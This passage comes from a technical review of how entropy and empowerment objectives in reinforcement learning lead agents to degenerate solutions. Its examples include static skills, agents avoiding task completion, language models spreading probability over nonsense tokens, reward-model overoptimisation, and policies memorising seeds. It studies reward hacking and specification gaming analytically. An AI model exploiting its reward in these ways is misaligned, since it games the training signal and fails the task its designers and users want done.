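Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so an agent can earn it without doing anything. Suppose a hall has four doors, each leading to a room with no other exit, and the agent can also wait. From the hall, five actions lead to five different places, so empowerment over one step is ln 5 = 1.61 nats. In a room, the agent can only wait or leave, so empowerment is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The best policy is to go to the hall and wait there forever, leaving the four rooms unvisited. A designer may want this from a robot that should stay ready for instructions, but it is a degenerate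 solution if the goal is to explore the house.

An agent can also be rewarded for trivial influence, as with the display in Viteri and colleagues' alarm environment that attracted the surprise-seeking agent. The agent controls the display's digit but not its colour, and control of the digit gives it one bit of empowerment each time the display updates. Their version of empowerment measures the influence of a fixed number of actions, chosen in advance, on only the final observation. In play mode, that observation comes alternately from the display and the alarm, so empowerment averages half a bit (0.35 nats) per step. In inspection mode, empowerment is always zero.

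Every policy that maximises empowerment therefore skips inspection, whether the designer averages the reward over time or discounts it. Inspection is the agent's only chance to learn immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but inspecting would take away its ability to change a digit on a screen.

How damaging this is depends on what the designer wanted. Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by the information it gathers, whereas empowerment was meant to measure control. An agent that keeps a display responsive is doing what empowerment rewards. But the formula gives the same half bit for control over a digit as for control over something important, because it depends only on the number and probability of distinguishable results.

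### Skills that end a millimetre apart

Skill discovery requires the agent to use its influence, not just have it. In *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), the program draws a random label at the start of each run and gives it to the policy. Each label stands for a skill, and the policy can behave differently for each one. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the label from only the states the agent visits. The agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator gives the correct label a higher probability.

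With K equally likely labels, the exact quantity behind this reward is

I(Z;S) = ln K − H(Z|S)

where Z is the label. The discriminator supplies an estimate that is never higher than the true value on average: ln K + ln q(z|s), where q(z|s) is the probability it gives to the correct label. With ten skills, a discriminator that guesses blindly gives each label a probability of 0.1, and the reward is zero. If it is 99% sure of the correct label, the reward is 2.29, and the maximum is ln 10 = 2.30.

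Suppose the agent learns ten skills that take it to ten different rooms. The discriminator recognises the skill from the room, and the agent earns the maximum reward, 2.30 nats. The skills could instead take it to ten points in a row, a millimetre apart, where it stands still. If the discriminator receives exact coordinates, it can separate these points just as well, so the agent earns the same reward and has no reason to go further. The second set of skills is also much easier to learn, because it needs hardly any movement.

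These *static skills* follow from a property that protects mutual information against another exploit. The ln|a| that an agent gains in differential entropy by making a coordinate vary a times as widely cancels in mutual information:

h(aS) − h(aS|Z) = h(S) + ln|a| − h(S|Z) − ln|a| = I(Z;S)

The agent therefore gets no extra reward for shaking harder, and changing the units has no effect. But it gets no extra reward for travelling further either, because a formula that ignores scale gives the same reward for a one-millimetre step as for a walk to the next room.

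Only noise forces the skills apart. If position readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres, points a millimetre apart are still easy to separate. A reading is closer to the wrong point only if it is off by more than five standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million readings. If the standard deviation is a millimetre, the same reliability requires a spacing of a centimetre, and ten skills in a row would extend over nine centimetres. A designer could use this by adding noise to the discriminator's input, but would still have to choose how much to add, as with the size of cells in a count.

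Adding more skills helps only slowly. With 100 labels the maximum is 4.61 nats, but 100 points a millimetre apart fit in a row ten centimetres long. DIAYN's action-entropy bonus doesn't rule out static skills either, since an agent can take many different actions that have no effect where it is.

Viteri and colleagues analyse the exact DIAYN objective in a five-state environment with two skills and three actions. One action leads to a state that reveals an unknown fact, and the other two lead to states that reveal nothing. The agent then stays in the state it reaches, with all three actions still available. The highest possible score is ln 2 + α ln 3, where α is the weight on action entropy, or 0.80 nats when α = 0.1.

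An agent can reach that score by sending each skill to its own uninformative state and then choosing among three useless actions at random forever. It scores equally well if one skill reveals the fact, whether always or some of the time. The two skills can't both reveal it, because they would then end in the same state and the discriminator could not tell them apart. An optimal agent therefore reveals the fact in at most half of its runs, and may never reveal it.

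This proof concerns the ideal objective in an environment that forces the agent to stop after one step, so it doesn't show that a trained agent with freedom to move would choose static skills. The grid example in *CIC*, with four skills in neighbouring cells, comes closer because the agent could have gone elsewhere, though it also describes only what the objective permits. Together they show that static skills can be optimal, but not how often training produces them. In practice, a discriminator with limited resolution or the randomness of the policy may push skills further apart.

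### Adding distance to the reward

An obvious repair is to pay more for skills that end further apart. The result then depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose a robot can move 5 centimetres per step and change the speed of an arm joint by 5 radians per second per step. Two skills could differ in any of these ways:

| Where the two skills end | Mutual information (nats) | Distance in raw coordinates | Fewest steps from one to the other |
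|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre apart | 0.69 | 0.001 | 1 |
| In rooms 5 metres apart | 0.69 | 5 | 100 |
| In the same place, with joint speeds 20 radians per second apart | 0.69 | 20 | 4 |

A reward based on raw coordinates removes the millimetre solution but brings back shaking, because the joint speeds are further apart numerically than the rooms are. Counting the steps needed to get from one state to the other gives the ranking most designers would want. This count doesn't depend on units, and it accounts for walls.

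A program usually has to learn these step counts from the agent's own experience, so they can be wrong in places the agent has rarely visited. Chance can also distort them. Suppose each press of a button brings up one of 100 pictures at random, and the picture stays until the next press. Reaching a particular picture takes 100 presses on average, as many steps as walking to the other room. A skill could consist of pressing the button until a particular picture appears and then stopping. Two such skills with different pictures would be easy to tell apart and, by this measure, as far from each other as the two rooms. The agent could therefore use chance to produce influence that looks genuine without leaving the television.

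## When a bonus for random actions outweighs the task

An agent can fail even with a clear task, an accurate simulator and a correct entropy formula if its entropy bonus outweighs the task reward. The bonus for a single step is usually small, but an agent that looks far ahead adds up the bonuses for all the steps it expects to take.

### How future entropy enters the value of a state

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), as described earlier, adds action entropy to the task reward with a weight of α. Two equations extend this to the future:

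Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s,a)] + αH(π(·|s))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state, and γ is the discount factor. V(s′) includes the bonus for acting randomly in the next state, so an action has a higher value if it leads somewhere the agent can act randomly later. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), and the state's value is then α ln Σ e^(Q/α).

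Suppose an agent at a junction can finish its task for a reward of 10, which ends the run. It can also enter a room with four actions, all of which earn no task reward and keep it in the room. With α = 0.2, choosing among them uniformly at random earns a bonus of 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.277 per step. With γ = 0.99, doing so forever is worth 0.277/(1 − 0.99) = 27.7.

The room is one step away, so entering it is worth 0.99 × 27.7 = 27.4, while finishing the task is worth 10. The difference divided by α is about 87, so the agent is e⁸⁷ times more likely to enter the room than to finish the task. It would finish the task about once in 10³⁸ visits to the junction.

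The trap depends on the goal ending the run. If the agent could keep choosing freely among four actions after reaching the goal, it would earn the same entropy bonus whether or not it went there, so the reward of 10 would make reaching the goal the better choice. The trap also disappears if α is below about 0.073 or γ is below about 0.973. A designer who raised γ from 0.97 to 0.99 to make the agent value later rewards more could therefore create the trap without changing the entropy bonus.

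### Agents that avoid finishing

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this effect *reward inflation* and shows it in trained agents. In the paper's simplest test, an agent starts at the left end of a row of five cells and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, which ends the run. An action is any number from −1 to 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move the agent right. Actions chosen uniformly at random have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Multiplying this by the entropy weight, α = 0.2, gives a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so after the 0.05 penalty the agent gains about 0.09 for every step it delays.

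Over nine runs, SAC with this fixed weight made hardly any progress. When SAC instead adjusted α automatically to bring the policy's entropy to a target, it eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more training than versions without the inflation.

The same thing happened with a two-legged simulated robot that could earn 300 for walking to a distant point and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million training steps, SAC policies began doing the splits and holding the position until the time limit, which earned entropy bonuses without walking. The bonuses faded at about 1.2 million steps as the program reduced α, but a policy that Yu and colleagues examined at 2 million steps was still doing the splits. Staying still also avoids the penalty for falling, but agents without reward inflation faced the same penalty and learned faster. This is a clear case of a degenerate solution that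 involves no fault in the simulator.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts the running average of the bonus, so that a step with an average bonus adds nothing. The other removes entropy from the value of future states but still rewards the policy for randomness in its current choice. In the junction example, the room would then be worth zero and the agent would go to the goal. On a harder course with pits and stairs, removing future entropy worked better than subtracting the average.

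Inflation can also be negative, as in the earlier example where the agent's range of continuous actions is so narrow that it should end its run immediately.

### When the right action must be precise

An entropy bonus can mislead an agent even if every run has the same length. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) demonstrate this with a two-step example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. Actions are again numbers from −1 to 1. At the first step, a negative number leads to a "good" state and any other number leads to a "bad" one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

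An agent that cares only about the task should go to the good state and act precisely. With α = 1, the calculation changes:

| State | Task reward | Entropy of the best policy (nats) | Sum | Value one step earlier (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.61 | −0.603 |
| Bad | −1 | ln 2 = 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.304 |

The bad state allows a range of actions ten times as wide as the good state does, which adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats to its entropy bonus. This exceeds the task-reward difference of 2, so the bad state has the higher value.

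The exact optimum would still visit the good state in about 43% of runs, because the two values are close. The trained SAC agent did worse. Its policy is a single bell curve over actions, which can't cover both halves of the range well, and it settled in the middle of the half that leads to the bad state. PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, learned the correct choice when trained without an entropy bonus.

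In this example, the agent prefers the bad state only if α is above about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues show that scaling the rewards in proportion to α recreates the problem at any positive α.

### The general theorem

Zhang and colleagues then prove that such a trap can be added to any decision problem with continuous actions. They pick a state and insert a new intermediate state before each state that can follow it. In an intermediate state, one range of actions continues to the original next state and another range ends the run. If the two ranges have widths A₁ and A₂, and the two outcomes have values Q₁ and Q₂, the intermediate state is worth

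V = α ln(A₁e^(Q₁/α) + A₂e^(Q₂/α))

The widths and the reward for ending the run can be chosen to give V any value. Suppose α = 1, one route leads to a state worth 5 and another to a state worth 2, and the reward for ending the run is so low that its term is negligible. If the first route requires an action within a range 0.01 wide, it is worth 5 + ln 0.01 = 0.39. If the second accepts a range 10 wide, it is worth 2 + ln 10 = 4.30. The entropy-regularised agent therefore prefers the second route, even though the first earns more task reward.

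Setting these values at every intermediate state lets Zhang and colleagues make the entropy-regularised optimum at the chosen state match any distribution over actions, without changing the optimum elsewhere. They add a reward of (1 − γ)V(s′) for continuing, which cancels the discounting from the extra step and so leaves the true optimum unchanged. Applying the construction to every state produces a problem in which the entropy-regularised optimum earns as little task reward as the worst policy in the original problem.

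The theorem concerns the exact optimum, so more data or longer training would not help. But the traps are built for a known α, and the proof doesn't show how often real tasks contain them.

### The control experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by comparing SAC and PPO on six simulated control tasks, with five runs each. SAC had α = 0.2 and PPO had no entropy bonus. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a four-rotor drone along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better at controlling a hopping robot, swinging a two-link arm upright and getting an agent around a wall.

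The drone results suggest that precision matters. SAC learned well in a simplified version that fixed two of the rotors, but it failed every time it had to control all four, while PPO succeeded.

Comparing SAC with PPO isn't enough to show that entropy caused the failures, because SAC also reuses old data and PPO doesn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an additional value network on SAC's data without the entropy term. At a point where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the ordinary SAC values were highest for driving on and drifting further away. The values without entropy were highest for braking and steering back, which PPO also favoured. The data was therefore sufficient to find the right action, but the entropy term changed which action had the highest value.

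They also built a variant, AdaEnt, that compares the two sets of values at each state and uses the ones without entropy if they differ too much. They applied it to SAC and to soft Q-learning (SQL), another algorithm that includes future entropy. The table gives average scores and standard deviations, and higher is better:

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Drone | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
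| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC with AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| SQL | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| SQL with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The drone provides the best evidence that entropy was responsible, because AdaEnt roughly halved SAC's penalty and made the results much more consistent. The vehicle results also suggest this but vary widely between runs. Automatic tuning helped with the vehicle but hurt with the drone, perhaps because it applies one weight to every state, though some states need more precision than others. Zhang and colleagues don't propose AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, since comparing the two sets of values is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

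### What the bonus is good for

The same distortion can help an agent escape a poor solution. In the wall task, moving straight towards the goal brings an immediate reward for progress but leads to a dead end. PPO's policy settled in front of the wall, and its range of actions then shrank until it stopped trying to go round it. SAC's entropy bonus kept the range wide, and SAC averaged a reward of 502 in a task that gives 500 for reaching the goal. The hopping robot similarly learned to lean forward, a risky move that looked worse than standing firm at that stage of training but led to higher rewards later.

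Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, isolated the benefit of an entropy bonus in a 5 × 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They calculated every update exactly, so there was no sampling noise. About 25% of random starting policies still ended up at the smaller reward, but none did when training included an entropy bonus that faded over time.

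The shape of the objective explains this result. Without the bonus, the two solutions lay on flat regions separated by worse policies, so small changes to a policy aimed at the smaller reward brought no improvement. Adding the entropy bonus created a path between the two solutions. Ahmed and colleagues also found that more random policies learned faster in simulated walking and hopping tasks, but they stress that the effect depends on the environment.

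Researchers also value the bonus for robustness, because an agent that has practised varied actions may cope better when its surroundings change. In Yu and colleagues' wider experiments, agents rewarded only for the entropy of their current choice performed about as well as full SAC or better, and were about as robust, which suggests that robustness doesn't require the riskier part of the objective. The bonus can also be faded out, but the robot that kept doing the splits shows that a policy can take a long time to recover from a large early bonus.

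### Language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. A video game may offer about ten actions, while a language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 tokens, most of which would make no sense as the next one.

A model can gain entropy by giving a little probability to many nonsense tokens. Suppose that, in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten are sensible and equally likely, which gives 2.30 nats. Spreading 1% of the probability evenly over the other 99,990 tokens adds 0.15 nats. A 512-token answer then has only a 0.6% chance of containing no nonsense tokens (0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.006).

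Text drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has an entropy of ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats per token. Summed over 512 tokens with a weight of 0.01, the entropy bonus for random text is about 59, while the reward for a correct answer might be 1. Averaging the bonus over tokens would reduce it to about 0.12, but the policy would still gain entropy by making nonsense more likely.

*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of an entropy shortcut in a language model. Before training with a simple entropy bonus, the model put nearly all of its first-token probability on meaningful tokens. Afterwards the distribution was almost uniform, and many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. The paper recommends encouraging variety only among a small set of sensible tokens.

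*TRE* (2026) attributes the failure of longer answers to the same leak. It reports that performance fell by 64.1% with a weight of 0.01 and answers of up to 512 tokens. One wrong token can derail the rest of an argument, whereas an agent in a grid can often walk back after a bad move. This also looks like an entropy shortcut, although the fall in performance is less direct evidence than the token probabilities.

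Other studies show instability but don't establish that the model exploited an entropy bonus. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models to write summaries that would score highly with a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences. They replaced the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model with an entropy bonus averaged over tokens. Another language model then compared the summaries with reference summaries.

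With 1 billion parameters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model overoptimised at every bonus weight, meaning that training raised the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. Training at 10⁻⁷ was more stable and gave reasonably good results, but so did a run with no bonus. That run won about 50% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. With 2.8 billion parameters, no version beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, although the usual penalty worked well at a rate twenty times higher.

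Entropy rose in the failed runs and fell in the good ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes the problem worse, but the evidence is mixed. Penalising entropy prevented the failure in the smaller model but was unstable in the larger one, and the run with no bonus shows that the bonus wasn't responsible for the smaller model's success. The models were exploiting the reward model, and the entropy bonus did not stop them.

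Entropy can also surge without a bonus. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) studies a training method that lets unlikely tokens gain probability more easily. Entropy rose early, along with the model's scores, but by step 80 formulaic words such as "so" and "let" dominated the uncertain positions, and progress stalled. Most of the surge came from updates that penalised worse-than-average answers. The added entropy was unproductive, but it wasn't a shortcut, because nothing rewarded the model for it.

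### When the training and generation software disagree

Language-model training usually uses two programs. One generates text quickly, and the other calculates how to change the model's weights. They should give every token the same probability, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make the probabilities differ.

The order of addition can change a result in the bfloat16 format, which can't store any number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078 after rounding. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such differences matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny difference can change which sub-networks the program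 selects.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether the disagreement alone can ruin training. Its researchers built a generation program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems, once with VeXact and once with standard software. The average reward rose to 0.753 with VeXact, but with the standard software it reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. Smaller models also became unstable with the standard software, including in runs with other seeds.

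The average disagreement was small, but in one of the smaller models the log probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1, which means one program gave those tokens about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

The paper suggests that training "exploits numerical artifacts" in the training program by finding weight changes that improve the probabilities there but not in the program that generates the text. This resembles a robot policy that works only in its simulator. The researchers checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the intended direction. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% moved the wrong way, while with VeXact none did. This fits the explanation, but random numerical errors could produce the same result. The experiment shows that a numerical artefact can destabilise training, but exploitation remains a hypothesis. The experiment did not test an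 entropy bonus, so it gives no evidence of an entropy shortcut.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is a fixed numerical artefact. It finds that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, and that adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer controls both the mismatch and the instability. This is compatible with the VeXact experiments, where removing the mismatch prevented collapse. The mismatch was therefore necessary for those failures, but how much damage it does may well depend on how large and noisy the updates are. These findings, too, are evidence only of instability.

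### Entropy collapse

Language models trained on task reward more often have the opposite problem, *entropy collapse*, in which the policy becomes so predictable that it stops trying alternatives. When a likely token leads to a good answer, training makes it even more likely, and other good answers become rarer. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which GRPO, a common algorithm, reduced entropy by nearly 90%. Models trained this way also did poorly when the researchers then trained them on a different task. These results are a reason to use some form of entropy control despite its risks.

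Rounding can also contribute to collapse. Many algorithms ignore further changes to a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a limit, such as 1.28. If rounding shifts the logarithm of that ratio up or down by 0.1 with equal chance, the computed ratio averages (e^0.1 + e^−0.1)/2 ≈ 1.005 times its true value. Tokens that should become more likely therefore reach the upper limit too soon, which holds back rare tokens that led to good answers. When Petrenko and colleagues removed this rounding and switched to a more precise number format, one algorithm's entropy rose rapidly in a task where it had previously collapsed.

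Some researchers advise against a fixed entropy bonus because the right weight changes during training. One of their methods doubles the strength of its entropy control when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level. If the strength falls far enough, the control changes sign and reduces entropy.

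## How policies overfit to noisy training trajectories

An entropy objective can lead an agent to a degenerate solution even when it is calculated exactly. In practice, training uses an estimate from a limited number of runs, and chance affects each run through the agent's starting position, the level it gets and the actions sampled from its policy. A policy can overfit to these accidents in three ways. It may have been lucky when it was selected, it may have memorised accidents that repeat, or it may have copied them from another system's trajectories.

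### Choosing the luckiest policy

Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 policies, each with a true state-visitation entropy of 3 nats. She estimates each policy's entropy from a batch of runs. The estimates have a standard error of 0.1 nats and are as likely to be too high as too low.

She then keeps the policy with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest of the 1,000 errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest is on average 3.24 standard errors above zero. The chosen policy therefore appears to have 3.32 nats, as if it visited 38% more places than the others. In fresh runs it gets a new error that averages zero, so its expected score falls back to 3 nats.

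This false advantage grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.15 nats for the best of 10 to 0.39 for the best of 10,000. It is proportional to the standard error, so using four times as many runs per policy halves it.

Selection still helps if the policies' true entropies differ. If those entropies have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the winner appears 0.46 nats better than average and is actually about 0.23 nats better. If the standard deviation is only 0.02 nats, the winner appears 0.33 nats better and is actually about 0.01 nats better.

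Selection also favours erratic policies. Suppose 500 of the equally good policies behave consistently, and their scores have a standard error of 0.1 nats. The other 500 usually get stuck but occasionally roam widely, so their standard error is 0.3. The top-scoring consistent policy will appear 0.30 nats better than it is, and the top-scoring erratic one 0.91 nats better, so the researcher will almost certainly pick an erratic policy.

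The same thing happens whenever someone keeps the best of several saved versions, settings or training seeds. Training also selects actions, because each update makes those that scored well in the latest batch more likely, whether they did so through merit or luck.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, shows that a comparison between agents can depend on which levels a researcher happens to test. ProcGen is a set of video games whose levels are generated from seeds. Keshari compared two image-processing networks in task-reward agents playing Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, and tested the same trained policies on three random draws of new levels. The p-value for the difference between the networks ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level on one draw and far from significant on another. Keshari did not study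 choosing the best of many policies, but anyone who made that choice using a single draw would be selecting partly for policies that happened to suit those levels.

Rerunning the highest-scoring policy with the same random seeds reproduces the same noise and the same high score, so it doesn't reveal how much of that score was luck.

### Memorising noise that repeats

With a fixed seed, a simulator's random events are the same in every run, so a policy can memorise them. Suppose ten rooms in a row are joined by nine doors. Each door has two levers, one that opens it and one that jams it for the rest of the run. The seed determines which lever is which, and a light marks the one that opens the door.

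A policy that uses the lights can pass every door on any seed, but a policy trained on one seed can learn a fixed list of nine pulls and ignore the lights. If both spend equal time in each of the ten rooms, both have an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats on that seed, so training doesn't favour the policy that uses the lights. On new seeds, the memorised list passes all nine doors in one of every 512 runs on average (2⁹ = 512), and it reaches an average of two rooms, including the first.

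Training on 200 seeds makes memorising harder but not impossible. The policy must identify the seed, and eight yes-or-no features can be enough because they allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Any feature that varies between seeds can help, including the colour of the walls. The policy must also store 1,800 lever choices, which a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can easily do. The agent that memorised 128 hidden mazes probably also identified each maze and stored the actions for it.

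The best-known historical case comes from Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that almost every game in the standard research version was deterministic once the agent's actions were fixed. Researchers had shown in 2015 that a program could match the best scores of the time by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. The 2017 paper compared one such program, the Brute, with ordinary learning agents on five games, and concluded that the deterministic games could not reliably distinguish memorisation from a robust policy. These programs were designed to maximise game scores. An entropy-maximising agent could also memorise action sequences, as the example of the levers shows, but the Atari results don't measure how often it would.

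### Testing on new levels

Researchers now commonly train agents on one set of generated levels and test them on another. In *Rogue-Gym*, Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019) did this with a dungeon game in which agents trained on task reward collected gold and looked for stairs. The training and test dungeons came from separate seeds. Some methods expected to reduce overfitting raised only the training score. Others, including a penalty on large network weights, slightly improved the score on new dungeons.

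New levels are a weak test of overfitting if they all have the same solution. Kanagawa and Kaneko give the example of CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and the coin is on the right. An agent that chose at random between moving right and jumping right completed about 62% of the levels. A policy could therefore do fairly well on new levels without using its observations.

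Keshari's more recent experiments show why a generalisation gap also needs a reference point. He measured the score of an agent that acts uniformly at random on the same levels, which he calls the random floor. The results for Heist after 25 million training steps were:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on task reward | 6.94 | 3.00 |
| Random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 |

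An agent in Heist gets a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so its average score gives its completion rate. The trained agent completed about 69% of its training levels but only 30% of new ones, no better than random play, which completed 32%. Agents trained for 8 million steps had completed about 44% of training levels and 29% of new ones, so the longer runs improved performance on training levels but barely changed it on new ones. Those runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

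A small gap between training and test scores is a good sign only if the scores are well above those of random play. A random policy also has almost no gap, because it has learned nothing that could fail to transfer.

Keshari also found that a policy can need randomness to perform well. In Miner, a digging game, agents that drew their actions from the policy's probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels. The same policies scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below the random baseline of 1.17. A plausible explanation is that an agent that always takes the most probable action can repeat the same failing movement forever, while random draws eventually break the repetition, but the experiments did not isolate the cause. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored higher than drawing at random from the policy's probabilities, 25.79 against 22.89.

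A policy can also have high action entropy without behaving in varied ways. ProcGen offers 15 actions in every game, but only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects, depending on the game. Between 32% and 66% of the entropy that Keshari measured came from choices between actions with identical effects. In Miner, for example, three actions all move the player left, so choosing evenly among them adds ln 3 = 1.10 nats without changing where the player goes.

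### Why exploration may be harder to memorise

The strongest evidence that entropy-maximising agents can resist overfitting comes from the ProcGen experiments of Zisselman and colleagues, whose result for Maze appeared earlier. With 200 training levels per game, the gaps in the three games they examined closely were:

| Game | Gap with task reward | Gap with state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
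| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

The entropy reward was the image-distance estimate described earlier, and PPO trained both kinds of agent. Only the entropy-maximising agents had memory, which they need to keep track of where they have been. This probably didn't give them an unfair advantage, because adding memory to the task-reward agents made them overfit more in Maze and Jumper. The entropy-maximising agents had the smaller gap in all of the 16 ProcGen games except Ninja.

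Zisselman and colleagues suggest that task reward is a strong signal for one specific behaviour, which an agent can memorise. In a maze, the route to the goal is a short list of turns, while the general skill of finding a route from a picture is hard to learn. A list of moves that explores every corridor is long and differs from maze to maze, but a simple rule, such as keeping a hand on the right-hand wall, covers most mazes. An agent trained to explore is therefore more likely to learn the rule than memorise the list.

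They also argue from information theory that a policy can overfit only to the extent that it contains information about its training data. The ideal exploration policy is the same wherever the rewards are, so it contains no information about them. This is not quite true of their own agents, which learned to avoid the goal in Maze. The argument also doesn't cover the layout of the levels, which an exploration policy could still memorise. In the lever example, visiting all ten rooms takes the same nine pulls as reaching the last one, so an agent that maximises entropy has as much to gain from memorising those pulls as one that seeks a reward in the last room.

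The entropy-maximising agents did learn to explore, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gaps. They earned over 90% of the reference explorer's score in Maze and explored every reachable part of about 70% of the mazes. They reached about 60% of the reference score in Jumper and 80% in Miner, where the reference may count places that no agent can reach.

A gap of 1.7% in entropy and one of 38.8% in task reward are not on a common scale. An entropy reward based on the logarithm of distance has no natural zero, so its percentage gap depends on the units. If the average reward is 2.0 nats on training levels and 1.8 on new ones, the gap is 10%. Recording pixel brightness on a scale ten times larger adds 2.30 to both numbers, which shrinks the gap to 4.6% with no change in behaviour.

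The 1.7% gap on Maze also varied. Zisselman and colleagues measured distance to the second-nearest earlier image. In a separate search over this setting, with three runs for each value, the same choice gave a gap of 7.7%, while using the nearest image or the third- to tenth-nearest gave gaps of 12.7% to 19.7%. All of these are well below the gap for task reward, but 1.7% looks to be at the favourable end of the range.

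More convincing evidence comes from what the exploration policies could do on new levels. Zisselman and colleagues built an agent called ExpGen from ten task-reward policies and one exploration policy. If enough of the ten agree on an action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps, then checks again. These were the scores on new levels of Maze, where success is worth 10:

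| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| One task-reward policy | 5.6 |
| Ten task-reward policies, with random actions when they disagree | 6.2 |
| ExpGen | 8.2 |

Replacing random actions with trained exploration raised the share of new mazes the agent solved from about 62% to 82%. This comparison doesn't depend on units or on the entropy estimate, and the improvement is hard to explain unless the exploration policy works in unfamiliar mazes. In Heist, ExpGen scored 7.4, against 2.4 for a single task-reward policy. It didn't help in every game, though, and in Plunder, for example, it scored 5.5 against the single policy's 7.8.

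All the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels and had the same rules of movement. The results therefore show that the agents had not merely memorised 200 layouts, but not that they would resist a simulator fault or a source of noise, because exploiting either would work just as well on the new levels. Zisselman and colleagues leave open whether entropy-maximising policies are also less sensitive to changes in how the environment responds to actions.

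Later researchers have used exploration to help a separate agent that is trained on task reward. In *Explore-Go*, each run begins with an exploration phase, so that the main agent starts from more varied states. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that, over 20 training seeds in a first-person labyrinth, this left the training score about the same but significantly improved scores in unseen situations. On ProcGen, however, *Explore-Go* (2024) reports that the main agent learned more slowly, partly because it had less data, and that the exploration agent may have been performing poorly. In both cases the benefit depends on the exploration agent reaching useful new states, so these experiments don't test whether exploration itself generalises.

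### Copying a planner's errors

Some agents choose actions with a sampling planner. At each state, the planner simulates many random futures after each available action, estimates how varied those futures are, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Planning this way is slow, so a designer may train a network to imitate the planner's recorded choices.

The planner picks the action with the highest noisy estimate at every step, so every trajectory contains selection errors. If one of two actions is truly better by 0.05 nats and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 nats, the planner picks the wrong one 36% of the time. Using 16 times as many simulated futures reduces the standard error to 0.025 nats, but the planner is still wrong 8% of the time.

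The effect on the network depends on whether these mistakes average out. If the network treats similar states alike, it could even outperform the planner by always choosing the left action, which appears in 64% of its examples. But if the network is large enough to memorise each example, it can reproduce the 36% that are wrong. It will then appear to match the planner perfectly on the training data, and further training will only make it copy the mistakes more closely.

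Some errors do not average out. If the planner uses the same random numbers in every state, its estimates may be wrong in the same direction throughout a region, and the network will learn the error as if it were a real pattern. If the planner also shares the simulator's seed, it can predict which door is about to open and go straight to it. The network does not receive the seed, so it can match those choices only by memorising the training levels.

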